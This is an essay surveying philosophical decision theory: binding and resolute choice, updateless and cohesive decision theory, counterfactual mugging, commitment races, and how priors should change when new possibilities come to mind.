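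Parfit then changed the story. In the new version, the victim's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. If he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. But the disposition has benefited him overall, because he would have died earlier without it, so on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse and be blown up. This is hard to accept, because he will keep the years he has already gained whatever he does now.

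Gauthier could avoid this by asking only whether the disposition benefits the agent now. The victim would then hand over the coconut. But Parfit points out that a person could then also break a promise whenever being trustworthy had stopped being useful to her. The hitchhiker has reached town and the driver can do nothing more for her, so she would keep the $1,000. Gauthier must count past benefits to conclude that she should pay, but doing so can also commit people to pointless sacrifices.

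The scope of a policy also matters. Suppose the hitchhiker once resolved to keep every plan that she had good reason to adopt, and this got her out of the desert. She later loses Omega's coin toss. Paying $100 is trivial compared with the $999,000 she gained from her general policy, so she should pay. Another agent with the same beliefs, who had made a separate resolution about Omega, should refuse. Gauthier can say that each agent's actual intentions determine what her policy covers, but it seems odd for those intentions to decide whether she has a reason to pay Omega.

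### Excusing agents who cannot bind themselves

The alternative is to keep ordinary decision theory and accept that its followers sometimes lose. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). Christopher Meacham calls their position the Binding Principle in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three never stated the principle in these words, but they confirmed to Meacham that he had understood them correctly.

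Their argument uses a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off accepting it. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 units. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

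Binding here means having an extra option that leads directly to the outcome a chosen course of action would have had. This differs from having a strong will. A resolute Eve could take another piece after the first 100, but would stop because she had decided to. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* compares a bound agent to an automaton that carries out her plan without making any further decision.

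If the Binding Principle is correct, the capitulation problem is no objection to updating on everything. The politician loses 30 units instead of 20 because she has no way to bind herself to refuse. With a suitable device, she could bind herself before the first blackmailer made his prediction. Someone who accepts the principle can advise her to pay every blackmailer while attributing her losses to the lack of such a device.

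Meacham points out that the principle also affects the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. In one of Arntzenius's examples, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential agent reasons that if she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7.

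An evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictions, so the Binding Principle excuses her loss. It does not excuse a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. Even with a binding device, she could not affect the box's contents, so she would still take both boxes and get only $1,000. The principle was meant to protect standard decision theory, but here it favours the evidential version over the causal one.

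Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an excuse that appeals to randomization. In a case from Gibbard and Harper, a man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable predictor expected him to choose. A causal agent cannot settle on either, because deciding on one gives him reason to think he would be safer in the other. If he could choose by tossing a coin that Death could not predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving, but that would be a different and much easier problem. Meacham thinks that a decision theory's good advice to someone with a coin does not justify its advice to someone without one. For the same reason, he thinks that pointing out how well Eve would do if she could bind herself does not justify the theory's advice to her.

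Meacham accepts a weaker excuse. If every possible decision theory has the same bad result for agents who cannot bind themselves, we should not hold that result against any one of them. This would not help ordinary decision theory, because Eve can avoid disaster without a binding device by following McClennen's rule, Gauthier's rule or one of Meacham's own. He does not claim that this settles the matter, since these rules also have counterintuitive results. Schwarz has some sympathy with the other side. He thinks ideally rational agents may need the ability to bind themselves, and he has argued elsewhere that they need the ability to randomize.

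Meacham's objection seems right about the politician, who needs advice about the letter in her hand and has no binding device. But a device would not solve her problem, because she would still have to decide what to bind herself to. On Reading B, she would bind herself to always pay. If she badly underestimated the number of committed threateners, she would bind herself to refuse and would have to keep refusing after she discovered her mistake.

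Schwarz makes a similar point about people who bind themselves before they know what they will face. Some philosophers recommend becoming the sort of person who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, in case the problem ever comes up. Schwarz replies with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1 million in a closed box only if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A second box always contains $1,000, and agents can take both boxes without penalty. Agents who would take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 here, and those who would take both get $1,001,000.

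Suppose an agent will face one of these two problems, and her credence that it will be Newcomb's Revenge is *q*. If the predictions are accurate, being a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + *q* × $1,000, and being a two-boxer is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000 + *q* × $1,001,000. She should bind herself to one-boxing only if *q* is below about 0.4997. Schwarz says that without more information about the world, nobody can tell which problem is more likely. A commenter answered that situations like Newcomb's problem are common in everyday life, because people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. If that is right, she should bind herself to one-boxing, but her choice would depend on what she has learned about people.

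## How far back to go: first beliefs, the moment of adoption, or only where you gain

Anyone who advises the politician to do what she would have committed herself to do has to choose a date for that commitment, because her beliefs about blackmailers have changed over the years. Suppose again that 30 in every 100 people would threaten her if she were known to pay. She loses 10 units for each committed threatener if she refuses, and 1 unit for each threat if she pays. The table shows how many committed threateners she would have expected at each of three dates, and which policy would have looked best to her then.

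| Standpoint | Committed threateners expected, per 100 people | Loss per meeting from refusing | Loss per meeting from paying | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any evidence, treating the two types as equally likely | 15 | 1.5 | 0.3 | Pay |
| At 25, when she resolved never to pay | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Last month, after years in politics | 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Pay |

McClennen, and Gauthier in his earlier work, would use her beliefs at 25, because she made her resolution then. Updateless theorists also advise people who never made a resolution, so they have to choose the date themselves.

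### First beliefs

After rejecting the Binding Principle, Meacham constructed a rule for agents who have no way to bind themselves. It has them do what they would have bound themselves to do at the very beginning. In his terms, a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every possible decision problem. The value of a strategy CS is its cohesive expected utility:

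CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon can be read evidentially or causally. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. This cohesive decision theory is close to UDT1.1, which Dai published in the same year, except that Dai's agent maps inputs to outputs and Meacham's maps beliefs, utilities and options to acts.

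Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, a cohesive agent needs no willpower and no earlier plan. She can first hear of Omega's game after losing the toss and still pay, as long as paying looked worthwhile on her initial credences. She can also respond to what she has learned, because her strategy assigns an act to each decision problem, and her current credences are part of that problem. For example, her comprehensive strategy could be to refuse threats until she is fairly sure that most threateners are committed, and then to pay.

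Meacham's second version uses the agent's current utilities and allows for her not knowing what her initial credences were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(ic*ᵢ*) Σ ic*ᵢ*(*wⱼ* : CS) × u(*wⱼ*)

Here cr is her current credence function, and she averages over the initial credences she thinks she might have had. Suppose the politician can't remember whether she started out certain that 0.1 people in 100 were committed or certain that 10 were. If *x* is her credence that she started out certain of 10, refusing everyone has an expected loss of 1.0*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) per meeting. This is below 0.3, the loss from paying everyone, as long as *x* is less than about 0.29. Oddly, if she considers only these two policies, an old diary recording her initial credence could change her decision about blackmailers, but a new survey of blackmailers could not.

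The oddity comes from taking "initial credences" literally. A newborn has no opinion about blackmail, and by the time a child hears of it, she has some experience of whether people carry out their threats, so even her first opinion reflects some evidence. Meacham has a different worry about the literal reading, that it seems arbitrary to prefer an agent's first credences to, say, her last ones.

Meacham finds it more attractive to use "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence, whether or not anyone has ever held them. Objective Bayesians think the same ur-prior is right for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow it to vary from person to person. Another reading, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. On this reading, cohesive decision theory resembles ideal observer theories in ethics,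 which hold that the right act is the one an ideally placed judge would approve.

For the politician, the ur-prior reading gives the first row of the table only if she ought to begin by treating the two types as equally likely. If she ought to begin by treating ten sorts of responsive threatener and one committed sort as equally likely, she expects 2.7 committed threateners and refuses. An ur-prior that spreads credence over every number of committed threateners from 0 to 30 would serve her better than either of these, since it would favour a strategy of refusing at first and switching if the threats continue. So an agent can choose her strategy by her ur-prior without binding herself foolishly, if that ur-prior spreads credence widely enough. But Meacham does not specify an ur-prior, and the notion of an ideal subject doesn't supply one either. Someone also has to decide whether the subject's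 "situation" includes the letter.

For people who accept a single correct ur-prior, Meacham also sketches a global version, in which a strategy assigns acts to every possible agent and each agent does its part in the strategy it ranks highest. By the politician's utilities, the best strategy is one in which nobody threatens her. If she receives a letter anyway, someone has departed from that strategy. Refusing and paying then tie, because she had zero probability of receiving a letter under that strategy.

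Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable on her initial credences instead of her current ones. He answers that if by "reasonable" they mean maximizing expected utility on current credences, they are assuming that standard decision theory is correct. If they mean following the cohesive rule, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current beliefs. He thinks the rule is justified because it gives intuitively correct answers. This is a fair reply to the charge of incoherence, but the rule then depends on intuitions about cases, and many people's intuition is to keep the $100.

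He concedes that the rule has counterintuitive results too. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the cohesive rule requires her to go even though she will probably drink once she is there. A blackmail victim could face the same problem. If she knows that she will panic and pay 3 units when a second letter comes, she would do better to pay 1 unit now, but under the rule she must choose as if she will hold firm.

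### Dispositions and critical points

The philosopher Justin Fisher chooses a later date. His *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* aims to repair problems in Gauthier's mid-1980s theory. On Fisher's approach, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was best to have at a "critical point". For Newcomb's problem, he puts the critical point before the agent visits the predictor.

If the politician's critical point is just before people start deciding whether to threaten her, she can use everything she had learned by last month. She knows that ten in 100 people are committed, so she pays. Had she known that only two were, she would have refused, even with a letter in her hand. Of the dates considered so far, this one does best on threats, since it leaves out the letter and keeps most of her experience. (She must still avoid treating the frequency of threats as fixed, as she did on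 Reading B.)

Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or causal decision theory. He argues for his theory because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raises much the same objection as Parfit's story of the burned manuscripts, that a disposition can bring rewards without making the resulting acts reasonable.

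One commenter suggested that a disposition to ignore threats is good, but that it is better to make an exception for threats that transparently come from an accidental mental glitch, since giving in to these doesn't encourage anyone to make more threats. This exception would save the man in Parfit's coconut story. But he would need to have thought of it by his critical point, and moving that point later to include every useful exception would eventually bring it up to the present.

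### Rewriting oneself today

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer already has reason to fix a policy in advance. Suppose Omega will toss its coin tomorrow, and today someone offers to rewrite the agent so that it will pay on tails. The agent's credence in heads is 0.5, so the rewrite is worth $4,950 to it in expectation, and it accepts. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls causal and evidential decision theory "dynamically inconsistent" because their followers would accept the rewrite today but, without it, would refuse to pay tomorrow.

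A reader of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a forum post from no later than May 2018, argued that there is no point in studying a theory that an agent would replace at the first opportunity, because an AI will not keep it for long. The reader concluded that reflective consistency, which means having a theory one would not want to replace, forces an agent to be fully updateless. Demski takes up the same idea more formally in *Understanding Trust*, where he asks which properties of an AI system persist when the system can modify itself and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

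Wanting to rewrite oneself isn't always a sign of a bad theory, though. Meacham points out that an agent who knows a coin landed heads, and that she will soon forget this, would like to turn herself into someone who always bets on heads. The cause is her memory, not her decision theory. Demski makes a similar point in the comments on his post. If Omega threatened everything an agent values unless it turned itself into some arbitrary agent X, it would comply, and we would learn nothing from this about how to decide. He suggests counting an agent as inconsistent only if it regrets the decisions that will result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. Learning that it lost a coin toss is such a change, so the argument from tomorrow's mugging still holds.

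But the argument gives the agent reason to rewrite itself whenever it happens to hear the idea, using its beliefs at that time, so it doesn't favor any particular date. If the politician rewrites herself today, she keeps her estimate of 10 in 100. If she did it at 25, she is stuck with 0.1 in 100, and she will refuse any offer to undo the change because she judges that offer by her old beliefs too.

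A causal agent's rewriting also leaves her exposed to threateners who made their forecasts before she rewrote herself. Suppose that only two of the 30 threateners are committed. Last year, 20 of the 28 responsive ones studied the politician and correctly predicted how she would reason today, and they will not look again. She can't affect those forecasts now, so if she reasons causally she treats these 20 as though they were committed too. She would lose 22 × 10 = 220 units over 100 meetings by refusing everyone, but only 30 by paying, so she decides to remain a payer. The 20 threaten her because they foresaw this decision. An agent who regarded their forecasts as depending on her reasoning would have refused and lost only 20. The agent that a causal decision theorist would turn itself into, which forum writers call "Son-of-CDT", is not an updateless agent.

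### A coin older than the agent

Rewriting itself cannot help an agent with a coin whose result it has always known. In a variant of counterfactual mugging discussed on LessWrong, Omega used a coin toss a million years ago to decide whether to make the sky green or leave it blue. The sky is blue, so Omega asks for $100. If the sky were green, Omega would have given a person $10,000 if it predicted that someone under a blue sky would pay.

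Paying is worthwhile only for an agent whose credence in a green sky is above 1/101, and everyone who has seen the sky has had a lower credence than that. If the agent has always known which result went with which colour, rewriting herself to pay Omega would always have had an expected value of about −$100, because she never had the 0.5 credence that made tomorrow's mugging attractive. If she learns the rule only when Omega explains it, she once knew the colour of the sky without knowing which result it stood for, so she may once have had reason to adopt a general policy of paying. We therefore need to specify her history before we can use the case to distinguish an agent who goes back to her earliest knowledge from one who goes back further.

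The writer who raised the case once concluded that the agent should keep her money, but later changed his mind. If the coin had landed the other way, the people who grew up under a blue sky would never have existed. Omega could still have worked out what they would do, perhaps without simulating them in enough detail to make them conscious, and its conclusion would have affected real people. These merely possible people would reason just as we do. If they reasoned "I exist, so the coin must have landed my way", the people under the green sky would lose $10,000. Real and merely possible people have to share one pattern of reasoning, so the writer thinks it should not start from "I exist".

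This argument extends the usual case for paying Omega to an agent who has nothing earlier to appeal to. It will not persuade someone who rejects the usual case, since she can agree that a merely possible version of her would have reasoned the same way and still see no reason to pay for its influence.

The same writer offers a second case to show that updating on one's own existence, or on being in a position to choose, can go badly wrong. Omega wakes a woman in the year 2100 and hands her a button that makes her 1 unit worse off if she presses it. She gets the button only if either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press it, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she would not. Suppose the two fates were equally likely, Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time, and she values humanity's survival at a million units.

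If she updates on having the button and treats her choice as evidence, she should be 99% confident that humanity survived if she presses and 1% confident if she doesn't. She compares 989,999 units with 10,000 and presses. But pressing is only evidence of survival, and her policy has no influence on whether humanity survives. Before she knew whether she would get the button, a policy of pressing was worth 499,999.5 units and a policy of not pressing 500,000.

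The case is effective against evidential agents who update. It is a weaker argument for going back to before one was born, because a causal agent who updates on having the button would not press it either. The same was true of the termite letter.

One reader proposed a compromise in which an agent gives some weight to worlds where she does not exist, but less than she gives her own. If Omega's prize were only $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay $100, for an expected gain of 50 cents before the toss. An agent who gave the other world 98% of the weight of her own would refuse, because 0.98 × $101 is $98.98, which is less than $100. With Nesov's prize of $10,000, she would pay even if she gave the other world only 2% of the weight. Under this compromise, the answer depends on what the agent values. But the compromise does not tell her what to believe about committed threateners, and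 if she uses beliefs from early enough to make her pay in the blue-sky case, those beliefs also leave out everything she has learned about the threateners.

### Who gains from the earlier standpoint

Demski's distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests treating cases differently according to who benefits. He calls a case "all-upside" if choosing from an earlier standpoint makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and learn what she put in the closed box. If the agent treats the contents as settled, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this even with less computing power, so she leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that chooses as it would have before running the simulation takes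 only the closed box and gets $1 million.

Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the agent who pays loses $100, while the gain goes to possible selves it no longer believes in. Demski says the claim that paying has a higher expected value is then "quite subjective" and depends entirely on the prior. In one of his examples from the comments, Omega asks for $10 and offers $1 million in a world that was always incredibly unlikely. Paying is worthwhile only if the prior probability of that world was above about one in 100,000, and nothing the agent later observes can show whether it was.

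A commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both counterfactual mugging and Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the agent in the second case runs its simulation and finds the closed box empty. If it then takes only that box, it gets nothing, and the million goes to an agent who saw a different result. The commenter thought the real difference was that the agent who loses the toss in counterfactual mugging exists whatever it does, whereas the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can choose differently and so rule out the world it seems to be in.

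Demski agreed, and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. In all-upside cases, a commitment definitely improves things by ruling out some possible worlds, whereas in mixed-upside cases it is a gamble. This formulation is better because it replaces the puzzling question of which self gains with the clearer question of whether the policy does better on every reasonable prior or only on some.

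Refusing blackmail is mixed-upside in some cases but not others. If every threatener is responsive and predicts perfectly, a refuser receives no threats, so refusing is at least as good as paying however many threateners there are. The politician then doesn't need to know what her earlier self believed about their number. If two of the 30 threateners are committed, somebody will sometimes threaten her anyway, and she will lose 10 units in exchange for other meetings in which nobody approaches her. Refusing is then a gamble that leaves her better off only if fewer than three are committed. Since she can hardly ever be certain that no threatener is committed, most actual blackmail is mixed-upside, and she still has to choose a prior.

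Demski suggests that an agent might use one method that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that gives some weaker guarantee for mixed-upside cases. He later added that he still used the distinction but had not yet gained much from solving the two parts separately. He also doubts that an agent can be fully updateless once it is uncertain about mathematics. If he is right, the claim that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness is weaker.

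In the same thread, another reader suggested that the agent go back to before Omega chose which bet to offer and reason from its own uncertainty about how Omega chooses. The reader was unsure which knowledge this removes and whether going back further would change the result. Demski had first taken the proposal to mean using Omega's beliefs, and he saw no reason for an agent to do that, since some of Omega's bets would be bad deals by the agent's own prior. Both came to think that the agent should pay nothing to an Omega that searches for bets the agent has already lost, but that paying may be worthwhile if Omega was equally likely to choose bets the agent had won.

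### Loyalty to a past self

Elias Schmied, whose post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* supplied the blackmail letter, offers a different account of why an earlier standpoint should count. He says everyone agrees that it is good to precommit to refusing a blackmailer who can predict you. He therefore invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He considers this tautologically a good idea and thinks people can work out the details later.

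Someone who has made the great commitment pays the driver after her rescue while thinking it is irrational. She pays out of loyalty to her past self, much as a person gets up early because she told herself to the night before. On this account, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied claims that this gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory without claims about changing the past or about alternate realities. It even covers Bomb, where he imagines the agent weeping and taking the Left box.

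Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He thinks it would be more elegant if agents did what is rational at all times, and he would want to rule that out definitively before accepting that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, and that the new framing could help when talking with people who find functional decision theory absurd. Commitment theory is not his own preferred view. In the sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he presents it as a starting point and then defends the metaphysical claims it was meant to avoid.

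Yudkowsky objected that a causal agent who makes a great commitment only becomes Son-of-CDT. Schmied replies that this makes almost no difference to human beings, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough to distinguish a person who will make the great commitment from one who will adopt functional decision theory. He is probably right that few people have been studied as closely as the politician with her 20 old forecasts, but his reply leaves the blue-sky case open. Another reader pointed out that a commitment made today, by a person's present standards, would make that person updateless only about what they learn afterwards, and they already know the colour of the sky.

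The great commitment also has little definite content. One reader was disturbed to find that part of her mind had started to make it while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. Another wondered whether he had just committed to always demanding $9 when dividing $10 with a stranger. Schmied has reassured worried readers that the details are open to investigation, and that if the commitment turned out to require something crazy, they could decide they had never meant that. This protects them from foolish commitments, but a blackmailer who can predict people can also predict which of them will decide, after receiving his letter, that they never meant to refuse.

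## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

An agent has not committed to refusing a threat if it can decide, after the threatening letter arrives, that it never meant to refuse. But if it can never reconsider, it cannot correct for anything it overlooked. Macé and colleagues propose a middle course, open-minded updatelessness, in which the agent reconsiders when it thinks of a possibility it had never conceived of.

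Suppose the politician resolved at 25 never to pay, when it hadn't occurred to her that anyone would threaten a known refuser. Years later a letter arrives, and she thinks of committed threateners for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she keeps refusing because that was her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what credence she should have given at 25 to the existence of committed threateners, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that is best on that credence. She still doesn't condition on the letter's arrival when she evaluates policies.

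Macé and colleagues use "time 0" for the moment when the agent becomes updateless. Whenever an open-minded agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, covering everything it can now conceive of. It then adopts the policy that is best under this new prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

If an agent has divided all its credence between X and Y, ordinary updating cannot raise its credence in a third possibility, Z, above zero, whatever the evidence, so the agent has to write a new prior. A closed-minded agent doesn't do this and never changes its plan, but it may find that the plan no longer makes sense. For example, a board game player may discover a rule that forbids the move she planned.

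The proposal prevents only some foolish commitments. A politician might already have thought of committed threateners but expected only 1 in every 1,000 people to be one. When ten people threaten her, she conceives of nothing new, so she keeps her prior and goes on refusing. Macé and colleagues also want agents to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them. That might help her if she came to think that no sensible principle would have made her so confident, but they leave the details for later work.

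### Chicken with an unknown kind of opponent

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor. He moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and dares only if she would respond by swerving.

A "crazy" predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is, so he acts as the committed threatener. He need not be irrational, since the label covers someone who dares by mistake and, in more realistic bargaining, would cover someone committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of.

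Let *p* be Alice's prior credence that the predictor is crazy. If her policy is always to dare, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1.

Always dare: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

Swerve when he dares: −1

Swerving is the better policy when *p* is above 1/10. This matches the politician's break-even point of three committed threateners out of 30.

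Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to always dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. If he swerves, she dares and gets 0. If he dares instead, she thinks of crazy predictors for the first time and has to decide what *p* should have been.

If she follows a simple principle and gives the two types equal credence, *p* is 0.5, a policy of always daring is worth −5, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this example unrealistic and suggest that she might instead consider how predictors come to be the way they are, for instance through evolution. If that led her to a *p* of 0.05, always daring would be worth −0.5. She would then dare, as a closed-minded agent would, and crash.

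An agent that updated on the predictor's move would swerve whatever the value of *p*, just as the politician paid everyone on Reading A. Open-minded Alice swerves only if her revised prior gives crazy predictors a high enough probability to make swerving a good policy from the start.

### When an open mind invites threats

A normal predictor also foresees what Alice will do after she thinks of crazy predictors. If he foresees that she will swerve, he dares, and she swerves once the thought occurs to her. If she had been closed-minded, he would have expected her to dare and would have swerved.

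| Alice's action once she has thought of crazy predictors | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if it can meet an opponent who gains by making it think of something new, and if, judged by the agent's new beliefs, its revised policy does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. Alice is exploitable when *p* is above 0.1, because the normal predictor's best move is to shock her, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0.

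Open-minded updatelessness has two versions. An ex-ante optimal agent always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior, even if this lets someone exploit it. An unexploitable agent does the same unless the revision would make it exploitable. It then keeps to a policy it found acceptable before it became aware of the new possibilities.

Alice's game proves that nobody can satisfy both standards in every case. When *p* is above 0.1, the best policy by her revised prior is to swerve after the predictor dares, but only daring protects her from exploitation.

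Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the unexploitable one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. The table supports them if 0.5 is a reasonable prior. An unexploitable Alice accepts a loss of 10 to crazy predictors to avoid losing 1 to normal ones, though she thinks the two are equally common. But if only one predictor in 50 is really crazy, Alice has revised a prior that left out crazy predictors into one that greatly overestimates how common they are. Always daring would then lose her an average of 0.2, while her open-mindedness loses her 1.

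They also concede that an ex-ante optimal agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded. It might worry that staying open-minded would lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or find that others can predict a closed-minded agent more easily, which would make its commitments more effective. In the second case, the pressure to commit early that drives commitment races would also push agents to stop thinking of new possibilities.

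### Choosing what someone else thinks of

Kokotajlo, whose post introduced commitment races, argued further in the comments that open-minded agents can be exploited. He imagined a threatener who knows that his target is open-minded and makes a kind of threat she has never conceived of. She doesn't update on the threat, but it makes her aware of a new possibility, so she revises her prior to include people who make such threats, and she gives in. If agents can influence one another in this way, each has a reason to be the first to do something crazy, which Kokotajlo saw as a return of the original commitment race.

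One of the post's three authors replied that this kind of exploitation is hard to object to. If Alice had been aware of crazy predictors from the start, and had thought them common enough, she would have wanted to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. She is therefore no worse off than an agent who had known every possibility from the start. Kokotajlo answered that someone who gives in to ordinary threats could offer the same excuse, since she too would have wanted to give in had she known from the start that the threat was coming. The author replied that the cases differ because Alice only allows for the possibility that her opponent is the kind who would dare regardless, without assuming that he will dare.

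Agents may commit on a poor prior because they think it dangerous to go on thinking, and the author also meant the proposal to prevent this. Under open-mindedness, agents can safely think of more possibilities, since the right policy is the one that a fully aware version of them would have chosen.

Kokotajlo allowed that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than current beliefs. If a threatener uses a tactic the target has already thought of, he changes only her current beliefs, which she ignores. To influence her prior, he needs a tactic she hasn't thought of. Kokotajlo wanted someone to work out how much this reduces the problem, but he doubted that it solves it completely.

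Some of the rest depends on how Alice chooses *p*. By definition, a crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. An opponent who invents a shocking tactic because he expects open-minded people to give in is responding to her policy, so he is a normal predictor, even if he looks crazy. If she counts him as crazy, she repeats the politician's mistake on Reading B of treating the frequency of threats as fixed. If she counts correctly, she may well arrive at a *p* below 0.1, and then a normal predictor gains nothing by shocking her. But she has to work this out just after somebody has dared, when it's easy to overestimate how common such people are.

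One reason to doubt that awareness growth and updating are separate processes is that a single event in Alice's game both gives her the idea of a crazy predictor and is strong evidence that she has met one. Kokotajlo described the proposal as sorting changes of credence into two kinds and keeping only one, and he asked what the sorting gains. The proposal's author replied that the two kinds give other people different incentives. Awareness growth rewards them only for showing Alice possibilities that she would have wanted to consider at the start, whereas updating also rewards them for presenting her with a threat she already knew was possible. This difference is real, provided she can keep the evidence out of her new prior.

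Another commenter thought no separate theory was necessary. If Alice knows her model of the world may be incomplete, she should allow for this from the beginning, which just gives her another prior, perhaps a more cautious one. The author agreed that she should give some credence to a catch-all, the possibility that all her specific hypotheses are wrong, and that this could prevent some bad commitments. But she would still have to decide what to do when a specific new hypothesis came to mind.

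### Old credences and new possibilities

Chloé de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) that people can often judge how likely a catch-all such as "something else" is. Many philosophers consider catch-alls unusable, since it seems impossible to say how likely something is without knowing what it is. Suppose somebody who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. If he knows that the giver loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think that the book is probably something else, though he can't say what. On de Canson's account, when he learns about short stories he divides "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again". His awareness has grown because he can now make a finer distinction, but his credences already covered every possibility.

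This would give Alice some guidance. Suppose she originally gave credence 0.08 to the predictor being of some kind she hadn't thought of. If she takes the crazy type out of this catch-all and leaves her other credences alone, *p* is at most 0.08. She then still dares, provided that whatever remains in the catch-all doesn't affect the comparison. If she instead forgets the catch-all and divides her credence equally between normal and crazy, *p* is 0.5 and she swerves.

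However, de Canson is mainly explaining how to represent awareness growth, and this alone doesn't oblige Alice to keep the total at 0.08. The account also has trouble with people who wrongly think they have considered everything, because they have no catch-all to divide. Alice seems to be one of them, since she starts out certain that the predictor will swerve. De Canson treats this difficulty as part of an older, more general problem, which is that standard Bayesian theory requires people to recognise every necessary truth.

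A better-known rule for awareness growth, reverse Bayesianism, comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. It requires the ratios between old credences to stay the same when new possibilities come to mind. If Alice thought one sort of normal predictor three times as likely as another, she should still think so after thinking of crazy ones. The rule does not specify how much credence the new possibility should get, so it leaves open *p*, which determines whether she swerves.

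The rule also has counterexamples. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, retells one by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. Her credence is 1/2 that the singer is Bob and 1/2 that it is the landlord. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then she realizes there may be a second tenant. The rule keeps the ratios between her credences the same, so "Bob" and "a tenant" must still be equally likely. She would therefore have to be certain that the singer is not the second tenant, even though she has only just thought of that possibility.

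Mahtani's example works because "a tenant" includes "Bob". Some versions of the rule avoid it by preserving only the ratios between mutually exclusive possibilities, so Pettigrew gives a second example. Someone thinks that Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. If he doesn't know how common any of these positions is, he may reasonably give each of the four a credence of 1/4. "Liberal" is then twice as likely as "conservative", though the two used to be equally likely. Anyone who wants to forbid this needs a reason to keep treating "liberal" as one possibility, when the person treated it that way only because he didn't yet know how to divide it.

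Pettigrew also tries to extend six standard arguments for ordinary updating to awareness growth. The extended arguments no longer support the same conclusion, since some allow any new credences and others require people to keep every old credence in cases like Jan's. He thinks that even the strict arguments apply only while the old prior has authority, which it has only as long as the person still sees the world through it.

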